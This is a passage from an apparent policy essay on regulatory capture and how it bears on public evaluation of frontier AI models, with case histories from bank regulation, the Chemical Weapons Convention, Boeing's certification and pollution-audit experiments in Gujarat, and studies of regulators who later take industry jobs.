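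Ayres and Braithwaite worried that companies would capture the group too. Its leaders might come to value their place in the negotiations, or trade silence on one issue for a concession on another. They proposed keeping the position open to competition, so that a rival could replace a captured group.

Competition of this kind may be difficult to arrange for frontier AI. Some test results describe how to do dangerous things, so a government would probably give access only to people with security clearance, and few campaign groups have such people. Full access would also do little for a group that can't read 20,000 pages. By Laffont and Tirole's reasoning, the group must also want the legislature to know the truth. A rival developer whose own model would fail the same test might be glad to see an alarming finding about a competitor published, but not the test method.

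### What an allegation of capture has to prove

Carpenter and Moss's test for capture requires evidence showing what the public interest is, that policy shifted away from it and that the industry deliberately helped cause the shift. They compare a weaker case to a murder inquiry in which a son argued bitterly with his father days before the father was killed. The son is a reasonable suspect, but the argument alone is not enough to convict him.

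Suppose a statute bans AI models that give serious help with a biological weapon. A public evaluator finds in March that a model gives such help, and in June rates the same model safe. The ban can serve as the definition of the public interest, and the new rating moves away from it unless better safeguards or further tests explain the change. Anyone alleging capture still has to show what the company did between March and June, perhaps from the minutes of a meeting at which it pressed for an easier test. A law could make such proof possible by requiring the evaluator to date its draft findings and keep minutes.

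Few cases pass this test. Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the American airline market until Congress abolished it, probably comes closest, but even there they find proof of industry action hard to find. They apply the same test to cultural capture, so the accuser must show that companies deliberately set out to change how officials think. Information capture that nobody intended would also fail the test.

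### Whether expertise protects a regulator

In Laffont and Tirole's model, an agency without experts isn't worth bribing, because it never finds anything to hide. But it doesn't protect the public either, because it never obtains proof and an efficient firm keeps its 100 every time. If an honest agency obtains proof half the time, the firm keeps only 50 on average. If the firm captures that agency, it keeps 100 again, minus whatever it spends on influence. Congress is then no worse informed than it would be if the agency had no experts.

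Outside the model it can do more harm, because a respected agency that reports no problems may reassure legislators and journalists who would otherwise have stayed suspicious. This is a reason to let outsiders check the agency's work, but hardly a reason to leave the agency without experts.

Where experts learned their trade also matters. A writer in The Conversation argues that bank supervisors must learn from the banks they supervise, which makes some cultural capture almost unavoidable and makes it easier for people to move between the two sides. J. Ronald Fox, a former US assistant secretary of defense whom Laffont and Tirole quote, warned that military officers who controlled contractors too firmly might damage their chances of a second career. But an official could also impress a future employer by being thorough, and only statistics on job moves can show which effect is larger. If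 such moves are banned, fewer specialists will join an agency, because they won't be able to return to their industry.

An AI evaluator could depend less on the industry by choosing carefully which experts it takes from there. People who have trained frontier models mostly come from a few companies, but biologists who can judge whether a model's advice would help someone make a weapon may come from universities and public laboratories, and can usually go back there. Checking a company's study also takes less inside knowledge than running one. For example, a statistician who has never worked on AI could see that a trial had too few volunteers to detect a dangerous effect.

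### Whether simple rules reduce capture or move it

Another approach is to rely less on what the experts report. Laffont and Tirole consider an extreme version, in which Congress refuses to let an inefficient firm operate. A firm then gains nothing by posing as inefficient, so the agency's silence is worth nothing to it and Congress needn't pay the agency to be honest. The public loses whatever the inefficient firm would have produced. They find that this policy becomes more attractive as influence gets cheaper. In the example, if c falls from 1.25 to 1, the reward for honesty rises from 80 to 100, while the cost of shutting the firm down stays the same.

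Their result supports a simple ban only where people can see a breach without the agency's help. Anyone can find out whether a company has put a model on sale, but it takes a test to find out whether the model gives "serious help" with a weapon, so the company still benefits if the testers keep quiet. A strict ban can even make this problem worse. If the penalty for an adverse finding rises from a fine of 100 to the loss of a product worth 1,000, the reward for honest reporting has to rise from 80 to 800.

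Laffont and Tirole also assume that Congress serves the public, which they admit is an oversimplification. On that assumption, limiting what Congress may do can only cause harm in their model. They suggest that limiting the powers of regulators may be worthwhile when no branch of government is reliable. But companies can also influence whoever writes the limits. A truck weight limit is about as simple as a rule gets, since a police officer needs only a scale to apply it. If Stigler was right, the railways and farmers influenced these limits when each state set them.

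So a simple rule probably moves some capture to the drafting stage. That can still be an improvement, since legislators vote in public, but they usually have fewer experts than an agency and rely more on what companies tell them. They are then as poorly informed as Congress is in Laffont and Tirole's model. A public evaluator could inform them by publishing, before the vote, a list of the existing models that each proposed threshold would miss.

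## Case histories from banking, chemical weapons and aviation

Banks, chemical plants and aircraft makers have worked for years under the kinds of rules lawmakers are now considering for AI. The Volcker Rule is a briefly worded ban on banks trading for their own profit. The Basel capital rules set thresholds that grew more detailed with each revision. The Chemical Weapons Convention combines a broad ban with numerical thresholds and an expert inspectorate. American aircraft certification relies heavily on the manufacturer's own engineers.

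These cases are well documented because they are famous, which makes them a poor sample. No congressional committee spends 18 months investigating an aircraft that the manufacturer's engineers certified correctly, so the famous cases can't show how often a regulatory design fails. The cases also differ in more than the wording of their rules. A treaty on nerve agents has different enforcers from a banking regulation, and the companies it affects have far less money at stake. If the treaty held up better, its wording may have had little to do with it. Case histories are more useful for tracing how people weakened a particular rule, and at which stage.

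### The Volcker Rule

After the financial crisis of 2007–2009, Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, argued that banks with government-insured deposits should not speculate on their own account. Congress put his idea into the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 as the Volcker Rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *Amendments to Volcker Rule Regulations* (2019), the rule generally prohibits banks from "engaging in proprietary trading", or buying and selling securities for their own profit. It also restricts their investments in hedge funds and private equity funds.

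Congress made exceptions for market-making and hedging. Suppose a pension fund wants to sell $50 million of bonds. A bank buys them and sells them three weeks later for a $1 million profit. This is market-making, and customers depend on it. But a trader who expected bond prices to rise could have made the same purchase, held the bonds for as long and earned the same amount. The law allows the purchase if the bank bought to meet expected customer demand and forbids it if the bank was betting on the price, so an official has to find out why the trader bought the bonds.

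Hedging is just as hard to judge. A bank that has lent heavily to oil companies can reduce its risk by betting that oil shares will fall. But a trader at a bank with thousands of positions can nearly always find one that a new bet seems to offset.

Five federal agencies had to turn these distinctions into a regulation. *The dog and the frisbee*, a paper by the Bank of England officials Haldane and Madouros (2012), compared the ban to a commandment but noted that the agencies' consultation document already ran to 298 pages. The agencies issued the final rule in December 2013 in a document of more than 900 pages. In most of it they explained their choices and answered comments, as American law requires. The rule itself took up about 70 pages, which is still a lot for a ban whose core fits into one sentence.

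Under the 2013 rule, the agencies presumed that a bank was trading for its own profit if it held a security for less than 60 days, unless the bank could show otherwise. Gibson Dunn (2019), a law firm that welcomed the later changes, recalls JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, complaining that judging a trader's intent took "a lawyer and a psychiatrist". The firm adds that the agencies never had enough staff to hear banks' rebuttals, so in practice banks couldn't rebut the presumption. If so, the shortage of staff made the rule stricter than the agencies had intended and gave banks a fair complaint to raise in the next round of drafting.

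In 2018 the agencies proposed replacing the intent test with a simpler one based on how a bank recorded an asset in its accounts. The banks had complained that the intent test was subjective, but they disliked the objective replacement even more. Cleary Gottlieb's *Agencies Adopt Final Rule Implementing Key Elements of Volcker 2.0* (2019) describes it as the industry's greatest concern, and the agencies dropped it. The banks probably objected because they also record many long-term investments in the accounting category that would have triggered the ban, which made the clearer rule too broad for them.

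The agencies made their final changes in 2019. They stopped presuming that a position held for under 60 days was proprietary trading, and began to presume that one held longer was not. Banks that already had to meet a separate capital rule for market risk no longer had to pass the intent test. The agencies also relaxed the conditions for hedging and reduced the data that banks had to report. A bank now counts as a market-maker if it trades within risk limits that it sets itself and that meet conditions in the rule, the Upper Cumberland Business Journal reported. Those conditions constrain the bank only if an official understands its business well enough to tell that a limit is too generous.

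Congress had separately exempted most banks with little trading and assets of 10 billion dollars or less, as OCC's *Bulletin 2019-56* (2019) explains. In 2019 the agencies also began to presume that banks with limited trading comply with the Volcker Rule. Clifford Chance's *Volcker Rule 2.0* (2019) warns these banks not to scrap their compliance programmes, because the presumption is not an exemption.

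The ban led the largest American banks to close or sell their separate proprietary trading desks soon after Congress passed the law. It is much harder to tell how much similar trading continued under the name of market-making, because the trades look alike. The growth of exceptions fits Braithwaite's theory that detailed rules help firms find ways around them, but it doesn't prove capture. Some of the 2019 changes removed duplication, and small banks had never been the main worry. The provision on internal risk limits is the most doubtful, because it lets banks supply the measure used to judge whether they comply.

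### Bank capital rules from Basel I to Basel III

A bank's capital is roughly the money its owners have put in and stand to lose. If a bank has $100 of assets, funded by $4 from its owners and $96 from depositors and other lenders, a $5 loss makes it insolvent. Regulators therefore set a minimum ratio of capital to assets.

The simplest such measure is the leverage ratio, which divides capital by total assets and here gives 4 percent. A risk-weighted ratio counts safe assets for less. If 60 of the 100 dollars are in government bonds with a weight of zero and 40 are in company loans with a weight of 100 percent, the weighted assets come to 40 and the ratio is 4 ÷ 40, or 10 percent. If the bank then persuades its regulator to cut the loans' weight to 50 percent, the ratio doubles to 20 percent with no new capital.

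The Basel Committee, in which banking supervisors from many countries agree on common rules, published its first accord in 1988. Haldane and Madouros count 30 pages and five risk weights in it, few enough that someone could work out a bank's capital ratio with pen and paper. During the 1990s banks exploited these crude weights, and critics called for finer ones. In 1996 the committee let banks use their own models to calculate the capital they needed against market risk. Basel II, in 2004, let them do the same for the risk that borrowers would default, and took 347 pages. Basel III, agreed in 2010 after the financial crisis, took 616. Over a generation, the number of calculations a large bank had to make rose from single figures to several million.

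The Basel Committee wanted banks to improve their risk management, so it designed Basel II to give lower capital requirements to banks that used their own models. These banks therefore helped produce the capital ratios that officials compared with the minimum. They could weaken the rule without anyone changing the minimum, and an official who wanted to object had to find fault with a model containing thousands of estimates.

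Haldane and Madouros tested whether all this detail had helped. They took about 100 of the world's largest banks, each with assets above 100 billion dollars at the end of 2006, and counted a bank as failed if it went into resolution (an official procedure for winding up or restructuring a bank) or needed government intervention during the crisis. By that definition, 37 failed. Before the crisis, the risk-weighted ratios of the failed and surviving banks showed no statistically significant difference, but the failed banks' leverage ratios were significantly lower, by 1.2 percentage points on average. In a regression that included both measures, only the leverage ratio helped to predict failure.

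The result reversed in a second sample of about 8,500 American banks, most of them small, of which 442 failed. In this sample, the risk-weighted ratio predicted failure, but the leverage ratio was not a reliable predictor. Haldane and Madouros offer two explanations. Small banks may have simpler risks, which a detailed formula can capture. Or, since American banks already had to meet a minimum leverage ratio, some may have bought riskier assets, and the leverage ratio doesn't account for differences in risk between assets.

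The second explanation is also the main objection to simple ratios. Under a minimum leverage ratio of 3 percent, a bank with 100 dollars in government bonds and a bank with 100 dollars in speculative property loans both need 3 dollars of capital. The property loans pay more interest, so a bank can earn more by swapping the bonds for the loans without needing more capital. Haldane and Madouros acknowledge this problem, which is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less informative once people have a reason to do well on it. The problem limits what their main result can show, because no international leverage rule existed before the crisis and many of the large banks in their sample had little reason to manage their leverage ratios. The ratio might have predicted failure less well if they had.

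They would answer the objection by giving the two ratios more equal weight. A bank that fills up with risky loans would then fail the risk-weighted test, and one that understates its risk weights would fail the leverage test. Regulators have also used a simple rule as a floor beneath a complicated one. When Basel II began, banks' capital requirements could not fall below 80 percent of what Basel I would have required, whatever results their models produced. Such a floor limits how much a company can gain by skewing its own measurements, and regulators can apply it without experts.

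A simple rule that is hard to manipulate can still be too weak to do much good if regulators set its threshold too low. Haldane and Madouros calculate that the large banks would have needed a leverage ratio above 7 percent to guard against failure in the crisis, and that about 4 percent would have best balanced missed failures against false alarms. Basel III set the ratio at 3 percent, which lets a bank hold assets worth 33 times its capital.

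In a small experiment in the same paper, Haldane and Madouros estimated models of bank failure on random samples of American banks, then used them to predict failures among other banks. A five-indicator model estimated on 100 banks did worse than assuming that every bank was equally likely to fail. With 1,000 banks it beat that assumption, but still lost to a model that used only the share of cash and similar assets. A regulator that has seen a few dozen frontier AI models has even less data, so a formula that combines many test scores into one measure of danger could easily mislead it.

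Some readers took the paper as an argument for having fewer regulators. Rehm, in *U.K.'s Haldane*, reports that *Wall Street Journal* editorial writers concluded that the United States didn't need more bank examiners. He considers the speech widely misunderstood. Haldane and Madouros do suggest fewer supervisors, but they want much more experienced ones with more freedom to use their judgement. They also praise a 2009 exercise in which the British regulator asked banks how much capital they would hold against the same imaginary portfolio. If one bank's answer is half of everyone else's, an official knows to ask why, even if she doesn't understand the bank's model.

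### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans its member states from developing, producing, stockpiling or using chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) verifies that they comply. The treaty defines a chemical weapon mainly by purpose. Any toxic chemical, or any ingredient for making one, is a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and "the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, law enforcement and protection against toxic chemicals.

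Like the Volcker Rule, the treaty depends on intent, and its drafters used quantity to check what people claim. A laboratory that claims to be testing antidotes but holds two tonnes of nerve agent has far more than that work requires. The Volcker Rule's market-making exception similarly compares a bank's stock of securities with the demand it expects from customers. This check is much easier to apply to chemicals, because research needs a small and fairly constant amount of nerve agent, while customer demand for bonds changes daily and the bank knows more about it than any official does.

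Alongside the ban, the treaty has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, which determine what governments must declare and what inspectors may visit. The UK government's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016) sets out the thresholds and the minimum notice of inspection for British sites.

| Category | Chemicals | Yearly amount above which inspectors may visit a site | Notice |
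|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Known weapons with little or no other use | Any declared production | 24 hours before arrival in the country |
| Schedule 2 | Limited commercial use | 10 kilograms, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes, depending on the chemical | 48 hours |
| Schedule 3 | Past weapons that industry uses in bulk | 200 tonnes | 120 hours |
| Other plants | Unlisted organic chemicals | 200 tonnes | 120 hours |

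The amounts that trigger a declaration are lower, generally a tenth of those for inspection, according to *Thresholds*, a page by NACWC, India's national authority for the treaty. A plant that makes 190 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical can therefore avoid routine inspections, but it still may not make weapons, because the ban applies to any amount. For AI law, the most useful feature of this design is that the inspection threshold decides only whom officials inspect. A company that stays just below it escapes some scrutiny but remains bound by the ban. If the ban itself started at the threshold, the company would escape that too.

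The thresholds are highest for the chemicals that industry uses most. That could reflect a sensible judgement about risk or a concession to chemical companies, and it's impossible to tell which from the numbers alone.

#### Inspectors and laboratories

The inspectors are full-time, technically qualified OPCW staff who usually come in teams of two to four. The organisation chooses sites with an algorithm that accounts for risk and past inspections. However, the host government must have accepted each inspector, and its officials escort the team throughout. At British sites, the escorts have to satisfy the inspectors' legitimate requests while protecting the company's secrets and minimising disruption.

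Any member state can also demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member state, declared or not, with 12 hours' notice. The British guide records that no state had ever done so. This is consistent with the threat deterring cheating, but governments may also not want to accuse another state and risk being accused in return.

The OPCW sends samples to outside laboratories and holds them to a bright-line rule, which it evidently enforces. A designated laboratory needs accreditation and at least two As and a B in its last three proficiency tests, and it must normally take a test every year. OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) listed 29 laboratories in 24 countries as of March 2026, with four under temporary suspension. Four laboratories, in India, Japan, Poland and Romania, had a C or D among their last three results.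 A suspended laboratory receives no authentic samples, even if it belongs to a member state's army.

OPCW's *Designated Laboratories* adds that the organisation doesn't disclose which laboratories worked on which case, so a government that dislikes a finding has more trouble pressuring the chemists. AI evaluators could adopt both practices. For example, somebody could give them a model with a known dangerous ability, without naming the ability, and record whether they find it.

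#### The seven-year limit on staff

Most professional staff at the OPCW may serve for no more than seven years, a limit its members adopted in 1999 (OPCW, 2003). This might reduce cultural capture, because fewer officials spend decades among the people they inspect. But nearly all of them will need another employer afterward, possibly in the chemical industry, and the OPCW loses their knowledge when they leave.

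The members mostly debated how to keep expertise and share out posts among countries. The OPCW (2023) conceded that the policy might limit its ability to do its work, and let its head extend up to ten contracts for at most three years each. A second proposal, to rehire former staff, failed that year because some states feared it would further disadvantage under-represented regions (Gordon and Ward Neiman, 2023, *Report by the Co-Facilitators on the Tenure Policy*). The OPCW (2025) then accepted rehiring for up to 20 posts at a time, normally after a break of three years, and scheduled a review for 2027. After more than two decades, the members had slightly loosened a limit they found too strict for a technical body. None of this is evidence of whether the limit prevented capture.

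#### The 2019 additions to the lists

In 2018 somebody in England tried to kill Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, with a Novichok nerve agent that the Soviet Union had developed during the Cold War. The treaty's lists did not include Novichoks, but the attack still breached the treaty, which bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon. The omission mattered for verification because governments did not have to declare work on Novichoks under Schedule 1.

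Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding them. Russia, which Britain blamed for the attack, objected at first. Kimball reports in *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals* that Russia changed its position once other members accepted its proposal to list further chemicals. The members adopted both proposals by consensus in November 2019, according to OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions* (2019). Together, the proposals added three families of chemicals and one individual chemical, according to OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022).

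The changes took effect on 7 June 2020, according to OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020). They were the first changes to the lists in the treaty's history and came more than two years after the attack that prompted them. A law that banned only listed chemicals would have left Novichoks legal until then. AI changes much faster than chemistry, so a list of dangerous abilities would probably go out of date sooner, and the general ban behind it would have to cover more abilities that the list missed.

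#### How well the treaty has worked

In 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the chemical weapons that member states had declared. This impressive result covers only declared weapons. The OPCW (2025) was still working to resolve questions about Syria's chemical weapons programme, and SIPRI, a research institute in Stockholm, reports that allegations of use dominated the agenda of the OPCW's staff throughout 2019. CBW Events recounts that several states opposed the members' 2018 decision to let OPCW investigators name those responsible for an attack, and that it passed only by a vote.

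Governments have put more pressure on the treaty than companies have. Nerve agents have almost no commercial use, so chemical companies had little to lose from a ban on them. The treaty is therefore good evidence that a ban based on purpose can cover inventions its drafters never listed, but much weaker evidence that such a ban can withstand pressure from an industry that could lose billions.

### Boeing and delegated certification

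A new type of airliner needs a certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator. Certification involves a huge number of technical checks, and federal law lets the FAA delegate testing and inspection to "a qualified private person". Since 2009 Boeing has had its own unit for this work, staffed by Boeing engineers who check the company's designs on the FAA's behalf. Boeing pays their salaries and decides their promotions.

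Laffont and Tirole's remedy of making influence more expensive does not work under this arrangement, because the employer already controls the engineer's career and can reward silence at almost no extra cost.

The 737 MAX was the 12th derivative of a design from the 1960s. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020) recounts that the FAA approved it in March 2017 by amending the existing certificate. When the FAA amends a certificate, it concentrates on what has changed, so a manufacturer benefits from presenting a new feature as minor. One new feature was MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a pilot's command, based on the reading of a single sensor. Faulty readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing a total of 346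 people.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published its full findings in September 2020 in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). It blamed faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness among Boeing's managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA", as quoted in the committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020).

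One assumption was that pilots would react to a false activation of MCAS within about four seconds. In a Boeing simulator, a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds and judged the outcome catastrophic. Some of the engineers who acted for the FAA knew about this result, but the committee found no evidence that anyone had told the agency. In a survey Boeing ran in 2016, 39 percent of respondents in this role said they had felt undue pressure.

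The FAA kept the formal power to refuse the certificate, but it depended on Boeing's people to tell it when to use that power. When they stayed silent, the agency was uninformed rather than captured. The committee's evidence of capture comes from cases where FAA managers overruled their own technical experts after Boeing objected. The managers may have found Boeing's arguments convincing, but that would still be capture in the wider sense that includes habit.

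The Democratic majority's staff wrote the report, and Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* notes that the committee's Republicans called it "partisan". That is a reason to be careful with its judgements about motive, though the technical facts about MCAS don't depend on them. More importantly, delegation was also normal during decades in which American air travel became extremely safe. The crashes show that delegation can hide a fatal fault, but not that the FAA would have found this one if it had done all the work itself with the engineers it could afford.

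In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but changed its terms. The FAA must now approve the individual engineers who act for it, and a manufacturer that interferes with their work faces penalties. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of any system that, like MCAS, can act without a pilot's command. For the most critical design features, the FAA must check assumptions about how pilots will react before delegating the rest of the work.

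These changes leave the engineers on Boeing's payroll, and the same problem arises when AI companies choose and pay their own private auditors. But the changes require the regulator to examine for itself the kind of assumption that proved fatal, so it needs staff who understand how pilots behave. It is too early to tell how well the law works. The January 2024 accident, in which a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight, is weak evidence either way. It resulted from a manufacturing fault, because workers had not refitted the panel's bolts, and the law mostly concerns how the FAA approves designs.

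## Experiments and statistics on thresholds, inspectors and auditors

Boeing paid the engineers who certified its aircraft, but a crash investigation can't show how much more the FAA would have learned if someone else had paid them. To measure that, researchers would have to change who pays some inspectors but not others, then compare the two groups' reports. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran nearly this experiment on factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

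### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 Gujarat has made its more polluting plants submit a yearly environmental audit. Under the ordinary system, the plant chooses and pays an auditor, who visits three times a year to measure air and water pollution and sends the readings to the state's environmental regulator. As safeguards, the rules barred an audit firm from serving the same plant for more than three years in a row and let the regulator strike off firms that filed false reports. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, when a proper audit of a textile factory cost around 40,000, so some auditors probably took no samples.

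Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year trial with the regulator at 473 plants, most of them textile factories, around Gujarat's two largest cities. They randomly assigned about half the plants to a new auditing system. For these plants, the researchers chose each auditor by lottery and paid a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a fifth of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers' readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

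Near the end of the trial, the engineers also made surprise checks at plants under the ordinary system. Among the pollutants they measured was fine dust in boiler smoke, which has a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors had reported that 93 percent of these plants were within the limit and that 73 percent were just below it, at 75 to 100 percent of the permitted amount. The engineers found only 19 percent in that range and 59 percent over the limit. If plants had been cleaning their smoke just enough to comply, or if a captured regulator had set the limit at a level they already met, the engineers' readings would also have clustered just below the limit.

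Across all pollutants, the engineers found 56 percent of readings within the limits, and auditors under the ordinary system put the share about 29 percentage points higher. The new system shrank this gap by 23 points, or roughly 80 percent. Several audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants where the researchers had assigned and paid them, so better auditors joining the new system can't explain the change.

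About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at plants under the ordinary one (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). For a common measure of organic waste in water, that would be about 43 milligrams per litre, more than the entire legal limit of 30. This estimate is less certain than the one for false reports, because a few extremely dirty plants under the ordinary system account for part of it. It falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if the researchers cap the highest readings. The reduction was mostly in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

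The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Nearly all of the reduction in pollution came from the dirtiest plants, probably because the regulator was much tougher on extreme violations. It threatened to close a plant or ordered its power cut off in fewer than 10 percent of cases where a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70 percent of cases where it was over ten times the limit. The law set a bright-line rule, but officials enforced something closer to a ban on very bad pollution.

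The researchers tested all these changes together because they had too few plants to measure each one separately. They also doubted that some would work alone. For example, a plant that can still choose its auditor will look for a lenient one even if a central fund pays the fee. There is partial evidence for two of the changes. Reported pollution under the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, but every auditor in that system became eligible at once, so something else could have caused the jump. Auditors also became more accurate at plants under the ordinary system after the engineers had unexpectedly checked their work. Higher pay probably wouldn't have achieved much without the checks, since an auditor whom nobody checks can keep the extra money without becoming more accurate. Nobody varied the lottery separately, so a legislature that copied only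 that part wouldn't know what effect to expect.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost 1,300 dollars per plant and brought benefits of 7,300 dollars, but their figure for the cost of reducing pollution covers only equipment. Two years was also too short to find out whether the auditors would eventually collude with the engineers who checked them.

### Letting officials choose where to inspect

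In an experiment described in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018), the same researchers doubled the rate at which the regulator inspected some plants and made it assign the extra visits at random. Those plants complied only slightly more than the others.

When officials chose which plants to inspect, they distributed their visits very unevenly. Half of the plants had fewer than one inspection a year, while the plants they expected to be dirtiest might have ten. Duflo and colleagues used the results to estimate a model of how plants respond to inspections. In the model, the visits that officials chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits.

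This counts against one possible defence against capture, giving officials no say in whom they inspect. A lottery stops officials from sparing a friendly company, but it also sends inspectors to many plants where there is little wrongdoing to find. If the model is right, a lottery would have lost about two-thirds of the benefit of these visits. It would be worth using only if officials were so close to the industry that their own choices lost even more. However, the factor of three comes from a simulation, and the regulator had agreed to let outsiders study it, which a badly captured agency might not do.

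Random checks worked much better on the auditors in the earlier trial, probably because every auditor could lose money or future work over a false reading, while a plant slightly over the limit faced little risk from an inspector.

Officials in Gujarat chose which plants to inspect well despite poor information on plant pollution, and Duflo and colleagues conclude that better monitoring would have reduced emissions further. But the officials chose only which plants to inspect, and the same numerical pollution limits applied everywhere. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether officials can also be trusted to decide what a vague duty means, as they would under the broad principles that Braithwaite prefers.

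### Two supervisors for the same bank

American banking provides evidence on how differently officials can apply the same rules. State-chartered banks have a state and a federal supervisor, who take turns examining them every 12 or 18 months and rate each bank from 1 (sound) to 5 (close to failure). *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compared the ratings that the two supervisors gave to the same bank. Because the law fixes the rotation in advance, a bank's bad years shouldn't keep coinciding with one supervisor's turn. *Supervising Failing Banks* (2026) uses the same rotation to study the 2007–2009 crisis and reports a statistical check that supports treating the rotation as close to random.

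*Inconsistent Regulators* reports that federal supervisors lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors did, and that state supervisors partly reversed this by raising ratings more often. The study covered banks with assets below 10 billion dollars from 1996 to 2010, according to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* Banks that state supervisors had treated relatively leniently were more likely to get into severe distress later. This suggests that the leniency was often a mistake, and that the difference in ratings was not simply due to federal supervisors being too harsh.

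Agarwal and colleagues attribute the leniency to state supervisors' greater concern for the local economy and to differences in staff and money between state and federal supervisors. The researchers found no support for corruption, in which they include the hope of a later job in banking. An agency short of skilled staff can therefore look captured when it is merely weak, and stricter ethics rules would do little to help it. This explanation is less certain than the difference in ratings, because state budgets were not randomly assigned.

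A state or country that relies on a few AI developers for jobs and tax revenue might be lenient for similar reasons. A clearer legal threshold would help only partly, since these supervisors already applied identical rules.

### Future jobs in industry

The bank study is unusual in finding that future jobs had no effect. In other agencies, there is good evidence that officials are sometimes lenient towards future employers and sometimes extra tough, which may impress them.

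The US patent office provides the clearest evidence of leniency. Examiners there decide whether to approve each application, and many later join law firms that file applications for inventors. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, linked decisions on more than a million applications to the examiners who made them and the firms that later hired those examiners. Examiners granted 12.6 to 17.6 percent more patents to their future employers than to other firms. If an examiner approved 50 of every 100 applications from other firms, she would approve 56 to 59 of every 100 from the firm that later hired her.

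There could be an innocent explanation for this. A firm might like to hire examiners who already admire its kind of work, or examiners might pick out their favourite firm's easiest cases. Tabakovic and Wollmann have several answers:

- The patent office allocates applications roughly at random within each specialist group, so examiners have little chance to pick easy ones.
- Examiners were also more generous to other firms in the same postal district as the one that hired them, as if they were keeping several possible employers happy.
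- The effect was strongest in years when firms were hiring many examiners, as *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* notes.
- Examiners who later left often took jobs near their old university, and they had granted more patents to firms in that area. Examiners who stayed at the patent office showed no such pattern.

Later patents cited the affected patents 21 to 27 percent less often, which suggests that weaker inventions were receiving patents. The working paper hasn't been peer-reviewed, but an innocent explanation would have to account for all of these patterns. Tabakovic and Wollmann stress that the patterns don't require an explicit bargain, because an unspoken understanding or a social norm would produce the same ones.

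deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, found nearly the opposite at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the regulator of American financial markets. They followed 336 of its trial lawyers through 284 civil cases about false accounting, filed between 1990 and 2007. About 31 percent of the lawyers left for private law firms. Those who joined firms that often defended clients against the SEC had been tougher than their colleagues. When deHaan and colleagues compared a lawyer whose later firm did a typical amount of this work with one whose firm did considerably more, damages were 28 percent higher in the second lawyer's cases. Criminal proceedings and charges against the chief executive were each about 7 percent more likely.

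However, enforcement was weaker on some measures when the lawyer worked in Washington, close to senior officials, or later joined a firm that employed many former SEC staff. In those cases, the firm may be paying more for contacts than for skill in court.

The SEC study also covers only what happens after the agency files charges. A lawyer who wanted to please an industry could recommend dropping an investigation before then, and the SEC doesn't publish data on dropped investigations. Michael Smallberg of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, raised this objection in The New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*. His group had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before any case reached court. In *Revolving Elites*, Cox and Thomas (2019) call the research inconclusive on whether these job moves have weakened the SEC.

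The two results may both be right, because a patent examiner's future employer wants something different from an SEC lawyer's. A law firm that files patent applications benefits directly when the examiner grants them. A law firm that defends companies against the SEC doesn't pay the damages, and may attract more clients if the SEC is feared. The studies also make different comparisons. Tabakovic and Wollmann compare how one examiner treats different firms, while deHaan and colleagues mostly compare lawyers with each other. An official could be tough in general and still go easy on one favoured firm. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) likewise concludes from the literature that the effect can vary by agency.

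A specialist who tests AI models at a public evaluator looks more like the patent examiner. Her most likely private employers are the developers whose models she tests, and each benefits directly from a favourable result. If she decides not to pursue a worrying result, outsiders may never hear of it, as with the SEC's dropped investigations. The evaluator could record every such decision and let researchers later compare these records with the jobs staff took next. Banning staff from joining developers would deter recruits, and Tabakovic and Wollmann warn that even a waiting period could. They add that the hope of a better job may make officials work harder even while it biases them.

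### Firms that stop at 49 employees

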